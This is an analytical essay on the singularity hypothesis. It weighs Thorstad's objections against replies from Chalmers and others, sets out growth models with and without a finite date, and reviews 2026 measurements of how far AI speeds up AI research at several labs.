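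Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. Very few things grow exponentially or faster through many orders of magnitude, so the claim starts with a low probability, and only strong evidence should raise it much. In the comments under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that the world economy may be such a case. On some analyses its growth rate has been rising over the very long run, and it doesn't seem extraordinary to suppose that this will roughly continue. The reader conceded that this wouldn't by itself imply an explosion in intelligence. Thorstad also has a good counterexample in world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite in 2026, but its growth later slowed.

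Good ideas also tend to become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without throwing anything back, so that the remaining fish are deeper and warier. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. He argues that the difficulty lies in the discoveries that remain, not in who is looking for them, so giving the research to an AI doesn't remove it.

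The same reader gave what is probably the best reply to this, which is that harder problems slow progress only if difficulty grows faster than effort. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, but AI of twice the ability does research twice as fast. Then each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research, it takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows. Thorstad's examples show that difficulty rises, but they don't show which of these cases AI research resembles, and finding out requires measurement.

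Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. A process can't run faster than its slowest part. If you can speed up nine-tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Hardware is an obvious candidate for the slow part, because someone has to mine the materials, build the factories and generate the power. This is a serious objection to a takeoff in days. But a tenfold speed-up is exactly what MacAskill and Moorhouse meant by a century of progress in a decade, so Thorstad's own illustration is compatible with most of what worried them. If half of the work couldn't be sped up, though, the whole job would get at most twice as fast.

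Thorstad also points to physical limits. He argues that growth must eventually slow because the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they take too much power, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers had already accepted that physics sets limits, but saw little reason to think the human brain is near them. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. He also expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Thorstad shows that limits exist, but to answer Chalmers he would have to show that they are low enough to keep machines from far outpacing us.

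The last doubt is whether intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in each field. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

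Part of this pattern comes from the scale of measurement. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the weather or to oil reservoirs.

Another reply is that research could speed up without any single machine becoming much more intelligent, because people could run more copies of it. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad and other critics, and by default they assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies don't all work on the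 same task. He imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava, whose copies would start out with the same ideas but could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less and less talented people. The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would each contribute roughly as much as the first, but thought that a firm made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory" in which everyone shared her blind spots. Their disagreement is mainly about how much each copy would add once there were very many, as there would have to be for an intelligence explosion.

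### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Thorstad then examines the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offered. The comparison between Turing and an average person is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't clear that the machines he designed could design anything. This criticism seems right. Chalmers can reply that he needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system and for a limited number of generations, but the comparison with Turing is still very weak support for 49 generations.

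Bostrom suggested that once someone had simulated a human brain, quick improvements would follow, for instance by leaving out unnecessary detail so that the simulation ran faster. He also suggested that a system could gain a lot by reading the whole Library of Congress or moving to better hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight in software might be enough to start an explosion, or that a machine might reach a point where its own general reasoning took over the work of improving it. Thorstad replies that these suggestions restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it. This is a fair criticism of the book, but Kirk-Giannini and Davidson have since tried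 to supply some evidence, with data on progress in machine learning and a model of when growth would take off.

Thorstad's criticism of the argument from Moore's law is less successful than it looks. He objects that transistors are not intelligence and that the effort was far from constant, since keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising. But recalcitrance is the effort per extra *unit*, and doubling every two years for 43 years makes the rate at which transistors are added about three million times as high. With only eighteen times the effort, the effort per extra transistor had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in step with transistor counts, Bostrom's fraction would still give growth faster than exponential.

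The answer therefore depends almost entirely on Thorstad's other point, that intelligence does *not* rise in proportion to transistor counts. If each doubling of transistors adds a fixed amount of intelligence, then the effort per unit of intelligence did rise eighteenfold, and no intelligence explosion follows. The same fifty years of history can support either conclusion, depending on what counts as a unit of intelligence.

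### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Many people have long doubted that intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have ten or a hundred times as much of. People who are good at mathematics may be bad at judging character, and nobody has a scale that covers Einstein, a mouse and a chess program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that any measure humans devised would be so centred on humans that it would distort what it was meant to measure.

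Chalmers concedes part of this, noting that for any scale of intelligence on which his argument works, there will almost certainly be a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive judgements reasonably well, but intuition does little to help us decide whether one machine is 10% more intelligent than another.

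His better reply is that the argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs some ability, which he calls G, such that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. It also needs another ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be skill at programming and H some kind of reasoning. If we can build a better programmer than ourselves, and better programmers can build still better ones, then programming skill explodes and reasoning improves with it. He replied to Dennett that even a human-centred measure would capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would still matter enormously.

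This answers the charge that the argument is meaningless, but it makes the argument harder to prove, because every ability now needs its own evidence. Machines might get better at programming very quickly without gaining much skill at persuading people, fighting wars or making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question how closely such abilities go together. He suggests that a machine that is good at programming but lacks another ability might still be able to build systems that have it. That seems plausible for chess, where a mediocre player can write a program that beats grandmasters. It is less plausible for wisdom, since it is hard to train or test for something you can't recognise.

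### Never, or only slowly?

Thorstad doesn't claim that a singularity is physically impossible, and most of his objections, if correct, would slow one rather than prevent it. An objection rules out a singularity only if it implies that machines can't get far past the human level. Gains that shrink as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/4 would impose such a limit, as would a low enough physical ceiling. Bottlenecks and scarcer ideas mainly cause delay. Even in the 88-year version, Chalmers's 49 generations end in AI++, which contradicts predictions that it would arrive within days but is consistent with an argument that allows centuries.

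Critics also disagree with Thorstad about how much growth a singularity needs. Under the forum summary, a reader asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. Thorstad answered that without sustained growth you get something like world population between 1800 and 2000, which is impressive but hardly comparable to falling into a black hole. The reader replied that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents in the world and lose control of their future, however long growth continues after that. If the question is when people lose the ability to correct mistakes, the reader has the stronger argument, because nobody has shown that a machine must be a thousand times more intelligent than a person for people to lose control. But Thorstad is right that a short burst of growth might end before machines were intelligent enough for that to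 happen.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, but that the case for it is much stronger and the objections much less compelling. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

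Machine intelligence could grow too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion and still not be harmless, since a thousandfold increase might take only four or five terms of a parliament. Thorstad gives two examples of exponential growth that may be too slow to count. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty.

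## What kind of growth would give the singularity a date?

Growth can give the singularity a mathematical date only if its percentage rate rises over time, and even that isn't always enough. Exponential growth, whether 2% a year or a doubling every two years, gives no date because the growing quantity is still finite in every year.

Let A be the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that how fast A rises depends only on how high it already is. Many modellers write this as

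*rate of improvement = k × A^r*

where k sets the general pace and the exponent r determines how much faster progress gets as A rises. Dividing by A turns this into percentage growth, which is k × A^(r − 1). If r is exactly 1, A drops out, the percentage never changes and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, the percentage falls as A rises, so progress slows down in relative terms even if it never stops. If r is more than 1, the percentage rises with A, which makes A rise faster still.

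If A is 1 today and k is 1 per year, then with r = 1.5 the first doubling takes about seven months, and each later doubling takes 29% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so A passes every finite value before the two years are up. This is singular growth, and with the same starting values, A becomes infinite after 1/(r − 1) years for any r above 1.

| r | First doubling | Each later doubling | A after one year | Time to infinity |
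|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.5 months | 3.5% longer | 2.65 | Never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | The same | 2.72 | Never |
| 1.05 | 8.2 months | 3.4% shorter | 2.79 | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 6.7% shorter | 2.87 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 29% shorter | 4.00 | 2 years |

The date is very sensitive to r. Lowering r from 1.1 to 1.05 delays the point at which A becomes infinite by ten years, and if r is lowered to 1, A never becomes infinite. Yet after a year of growth, the levels of A in those three cases are within about 6% of each other, and nobody can measure the ability of AI systems that precisely. An economist who estimated r at 1.05, give or take 0.05, would have done very well by the standards of the field, but could still only place the date somewhere between ten years away and never. The date also depends on the pace of growth, k, and halving k doubles every wait in the table.

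This also makes an average date misleading. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.5. There is then an even chance of reaching infinity within four years and only a 2% chance of waiting more than a century, but the average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 give such long waits. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model in which improvements arrive at random times. If the exponent could be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the mean wait is infinite even when an explosion is certain to happen eventually and the median wait is therefore finite.

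### Where the exponent comes from

So far r is just a number. The usual way to derive it starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, which describes how research produces new ideas:

*rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but if λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve falls by 29% each time technology doubles.

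With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the population had.

Now let AI do all the research. Take A to be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power supplies. With computing power C, the workforce is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

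*rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

If C is fixed, this is the equation at the start of the section with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies percentage growth by 2^λ, but also uses up the easier ideas, which divides it by 2^β. Percentage growth therefore rises as A grows if λ is greater than β.

The forum reader who answered Thorstad was describing this case. In the reader's example, λ is 1 and each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, so β is about 0.585 and r is about 1.415. With the starting values used above, the model reaches infinity in 2.4 years. If each doubling took three times as much research, r would be 0.415 and the model would give no date for the singularity.

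Several recent papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9. The ratio passes 1 at the same point as the exponent, so it also shows whether growth accelerates, but you can't calculate a date from it in the same way. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. The wait is then five years, but mistaking the ratio for the exponent would give two and a half.

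The derivation also treats λ and β as constants. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because the feedback could weaken when data or computing power for experiments runs short. It therefore defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. An exponent above 1 today is enough for acceleration, but a date for the singularity requires the exponent to stay above 1 as progress continues, or at least to fall towards 1 slowly enough.

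A more basic problem is that A measures efficiency. As it rises, a company can run more copies of an AI researcher, but none is cleverer than the first. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent and presumably would where that was more productive. On the other hand, the equation assumes that AI can already do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tracks the share of research tasks that AI can perform separately from how efficiently it performs them. As long as some tasks still need people, more efficient software doesn't enlarge the whole workforce in proportion.

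### Four years to infinity

In 1996, Yudkowsky described a series that fits infinitely many doublings of computing speed into four years. Ord traces the idea back to Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference. If computing speed doubles every two years and AIs take over the research that keeps the doublings going, each doubling makes them twice as fast and halves the wait for the next. The waits then add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

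That is Ord's simplified version. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a longer doubling time and made the date depend on money. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including machines. If people spent enough each year to buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity in less than five years. With a tenth of that money it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold made the wait less than five times as long, because most of the acceleration came from the machines.

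Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, and he compared the result to getting relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

### Faster than exponential, but with no date

Growth can speed up without limit and still never reach infinity. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the monthly rate would eventually exceed any figure you chose. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called super-exponential. But the system's level of capability (A) would still be finite after any given number of months.

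The reason is how quickly the doublings speed up. If each takes 29% less time than the last, the total time is finite. But if the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, just as the gains of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 did in the dispute over McDermott's objection. An equation in which the rate of improvement is A × log A gives roughly this pattern. Kurzweil preferred that equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. The case is very narrow, however, because growth no longer follows this pattern if ideas get even slightly harder to find.

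Ord's main argument makes such growth much more likely. Equations like the ones above treat progress as continuous, so any improvement, however small, immediately speeds up the next. But real AI improves in rounds, because a person or an AI must design, train and deploy a new system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If every round takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to infinity.

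He turns this into a theorem with two conditions. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if:

- the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, which he calls the Zeno condition, after the ancient Greek philosopher's paradoxes of motion;
- the improvements, added together, exceed every limit.

Both conditions are necessary, and easily meeting one doesn't make up for failing the other. Here are two imaginary processes based on Ord's examples, each starting with A = 1 and a first round of one year. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* years and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, which take a little over two years, A has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite because the lengths of the rounds add up without limit. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to A. A is about 3 after four rounds and still only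 about 500 after a century, but it becomes infinite seven months later.

The contrast is extreme, but it shows that a mathematical date is a poor measure of danger. People would have had a hundred quiet years to prepare in the process with a date, and almost no time in the one without.

Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, so the objection to it must be practical. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A feedback loop in AI research can take decades for new chipmaking machinery, months for training a model, or seconds for rewriting the software tools around it. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of things to improve. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more, although companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.

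Suppose no doubling could take less than three months. Solomonoff's doublings would take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one would also take 3. At the end of the fourth year, when computing speed was supposed to become infinite, it would be 32 times its starting level. It would then grow sixteenfold every year. Li and colleagues obtain a similar result from equations in which each improvement takes effect only after a fixed delay. However short the delay, A never reaches infinity, though it can still grow faster than any exponential. The mathematics is not in doubt, but whether real generation times have a minimum, and how short it is, are engineering questions.

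Assuming that there is a floor and that each round improves AI by a constant proportion, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at the familiar rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate rises. Only this phase is super-exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
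4. AI approaches some ceiling and progress levels off.

The ceiling could be lower than the highest intelligence that physics allows, because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data about things people never write down. If growth followed these phases, fitting a curve to the second one wouldn't reliably predict a date, because the curve would go to infinity while the floor on generation time would prevent growth from doing so.

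Ord's conditions concern the whole future course of the process, so without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no finite stretch of data can show whether it will reach infinity. Evidence that progress speeds up as AI improves still counts in favour of singular growth, but he would also want companies to report their generation times. He warns that the difficulty of achieving true singular growth is no reason to relax. If AI made research ten times as fast and the shape of the curve never changed, people would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

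### Infinity in one measure and 100% in another

Whether there is a date can also depend on what you measure. Suppose an AI system does a certain kind of task correctly 96% of the time, and its accuracy rises steadily by one percentage point a year until it reaches 100%. Over the same period, the average number of tasks per mistake goes from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. By that second measure, growth is singular and has a date four years after the start, when the system simply stops making mistakes on those tasks.

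Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe this. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one infinity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the first was an artefact of the choice of coordinates and the second was not. This makes the black hole imagery that Vinge and Kurzweil both used a little awkward.

The same caution applies to one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the "time horizon" that the nonprofit METR estimates for each model. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per mistake. An infinite time horizon would mean a system could reliably do the kinds of task in the test at any length. That system might still learn slowly or lack originality, and another might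 do much harder tasks with much less computing power.

Some changes of scale leave the date unchanged. If a number grows beyond all limits by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Taking the logarithm can still turn exponential growth into a straight line, so whether growth counts as super-exponential depends heavily on the scale. The problem arises with scales that have a maximum, such as percentages, because a quantity can go to infinity on one scale while only reaching the maximum on another.

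### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The most famous date from an equation of this kind is 13 November 2026, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, derived from estimates of world population. They questioned the usual assumption that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope with nature better and grow faster. Using 24 estimates from the birth of Christ to 1958, they found that population had been close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. In the growth equation, r was about 2. The typical error was only about 7%, across two thousand years that included several technological revolutions.

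The fitted date was 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day, which was also von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. He and his colleagues remarked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve, but their purpose was practical, as they wanted governments to consider cutting the average family to just above two children.

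They also argued that the method had a good record. Using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the time remaining was shrinking as well, and the errors come to roughly 25% of it for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about 15% for both Napoleon and the three engineers in 1960. In Li and colleagues' random model, the uncertainty also stays proportional to the time left, even for an observer who knows all the parameters. None of the historical errors shows whether growth will keep following the curve.

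World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell by half. The 1960 formula gives more than 50 billion people for mid-2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the break with a limit similar to Ord's floor on generation time. On the 1960 curve, the time population takes to grow substantially is about equal to the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, so with fifty years left it would be about fifty years. Yakovenko argues that this time can't fall much below a human lifespan, so the curve had to fail within a lifetime or so of that date. He finds that a hyperbolic curve reaching infinity in 2030 fitted population well from about 1700 to 2000, and that population then departed from it. He predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030.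 That looks too low, because even growth of 0.8% a year would have taken the 2023 population past that figure by 2026.

A limit on how fast people can reproduce also can't fully explain why population growth slowed. With only that limit, growth would have settled at a high, steady rate, as in Ord's third phase. It fell because women in most of the world began having fewer children while living standards rose.

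### World output and the missing researchers

This suggests looking at production rather than population. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BCE to 2019. To show why growth might accelerate, he imagines an economy in which output depends on labour, equipment, skills and technology. Doubling the first three is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well quadruples it. If people reinvest the larger output in everything, including research, all four inputs triple in the next generation and output rises ninefold. Starting from 1, output goes to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Because each step takes a generation, this sequence never reaches infinity, but the continuous version of the model does.

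Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation, to allow for events like the Black Death, and fitted it to the data. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), puts the exponent at about 1.55. When the fitted model starts from the world economy of 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

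That last figure assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman found clear signs that it isn't quite. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above what earlier history would have implied under the model, so the industrial revolution looks like a real break. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The early data are also largely guesswork. The output estimate for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. And when Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy and let growth deplete them, output collapsed instead of exploding.

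Roodman treats the infinity in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run, and he thinks AI is the likeliest cause of another great acceleration. Jones's model helps explain why growth used to accelerate and why it hasn't since about 1880. The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that growth can be super-exponential if more output leads to more people, because the extra people have extra ideas. Without that link, and with ideas getting harder to find, even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population.

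In the world von Foerster described, better technology fed more people, and some of them improved the technology. That process stopped when growing richer no longer led societies to have more children. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI might restart it by letting people turn money directly into researchers. This is the same substitution that raised the exponent in Jones's equation from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. It would work only to the extent that machines can do the researchers' jobs.

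## Does AI speed up AI research enough for progress to feed itself?

Whether AI progress can feed itself depends on how much each better model adds to the research behind the next one. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure this. In 2026, AI wrote most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable models, but AI companies were also hiring people and buying chips very quickly, and improvements tend to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from better models to research was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires. The estimate is rough, and changing a single input can halve it or push it past the threshold.

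### Three responses multiplied together

Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models contribute more to research, and that research produces better algorithms. For each link in this loop, Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the result grows when its cause grows by 1%, then multiply the three answers. If the product is more than 1, a gain gets bigger each time it goes round the loop, and progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of people and chips. If it is less than 1, the gain shrinks each time and the effect dies away.

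The strength of the link from research to algorithms is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds every year, which means algorithms become three times as efficient. Research effort, which combines staff with the chips they use for experiments, has also grown about threefold a year, so the link has a strength of about 1. This is the ratio λ/β from Jones's model, and measuring it this way avoids having to estimate λ and β separately.

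Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many standard tests. Models trained with three times as much computing power score about seven points higher, and they assume that algorithms three times as efficient would have the same effect. In their units, the link from algorithms to capability has a strength of 6.5.

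Hardly anyone has measured the link from capability back to research. So they calculated how strong it would have to be:

*1 × 6.5 × gain in research productivity per point = 1*

For progress to feed itself, each one-point gain in a model's score must make AI research about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5) more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

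To see how close this was, they looked at a longer stretch. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold *uplift*, meaning that AI made them four times as productive. If every point multiplied productivity by the same factor, x, then:

*x^16 = 4, so x = 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09*

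Taking the square root of 4 four times gives 2, 1.41, 1.19 and then 1.09, so a fourfold uplift over 16 points means that each point added about 9%. Acceleration needed 15% a point, which would have produced a more than ninefold uplift over the same 16 points.

Feedback below the threshold can still add a lot to progress. Suppose a company permanently adds 1% to its people and chips, and its algorithms become 1% more efficient as a result. At 9% a point, the better models add enough research to raise efficiency by another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.32%, and so on. The gains shrink each round, like McDermott's, and level off at a total of about 2.3%, more than double the original effect. The company has to keep adding people and chips to keep its algorithms improving at the same rate.

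### How far to trust the 9%

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizon estimates, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Its 2026 survey of technical workers produced estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times.

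The calculation also mixes two models, combining the staff's ratings of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over the 2025 model. If Mythos Preview's lead was 20 points, the gain falls to 7% per point.

A more serious problem is that writing code faster doesn't speed up everything else in research. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest goes on computing. Cunningham and colleagues use an input's share of spending to measure how much research depends on it. By that rule, making the staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That works out to 3% a point, compared with 9% for the staff alone. They warn that research output tends to rise less than productivity on human tasks, but the 9% figure doesn't correct for this.

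Other changes to the assumptions make self-feeding progress look more likely. The threefold annual gain in efficiency covers only pretraining, the long first stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. Another estimate, which covers the whole process of developing a model, is tenfold. If that is right and research effort still grew threefold, each unit of effort achieved about twice as much, and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% gain per point is also an average over a period when AI went from being of doubtful help to doing much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those was worth 19%.

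| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Uplift was twofold | 15% | 4% |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| All the uplift came in the last eight points | 15% | 19% |
| Efficiency grew tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

Two of these changes would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. They are no less plausible than the others, but the correction for staff costs is hard to avoid, and combining it with either change would cancel that change's effect. The fairest conclusion is that the calculation makes such acceleration before mid-2026 unlikely but provides little evidence about 2027.

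Better data would help more than a better model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. They suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also find the existing evidence lacking in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. It consists mainly of benchmarks, or standard tests of what AI models can do. These may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over, and they can't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research.

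### What the companies have measured

Anthropic has published the most detail. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's products and systems. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

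Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast, but the comparison between the models is fair.

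METR ran a test that left much less room for easy improvement. It set AI agents to work on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimates that human contributors' time costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares them to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and then get little for searching longer. The result, which METR published in July 2026, comes from a single run, and stronger models have come out since. Still, frontier research is more like the volunteers' code, which has already been heavily optimized, than like Anthropic's test.

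Research also depends on deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the models are getting better at catching mistakes, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the people it works with.

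The nearest thing to a whole research project was an AI safety experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, which took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and how to score it, and the resulting method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

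Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less, and it may still have been small in July. The increase shows that the company thought AI coding was worth a good deal of scarce computing power, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went. It also counts slightly against acceleration in the model, because if research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms aren't improving any faster, each unit of effort is achieving less.

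### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined its own rate of progress and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

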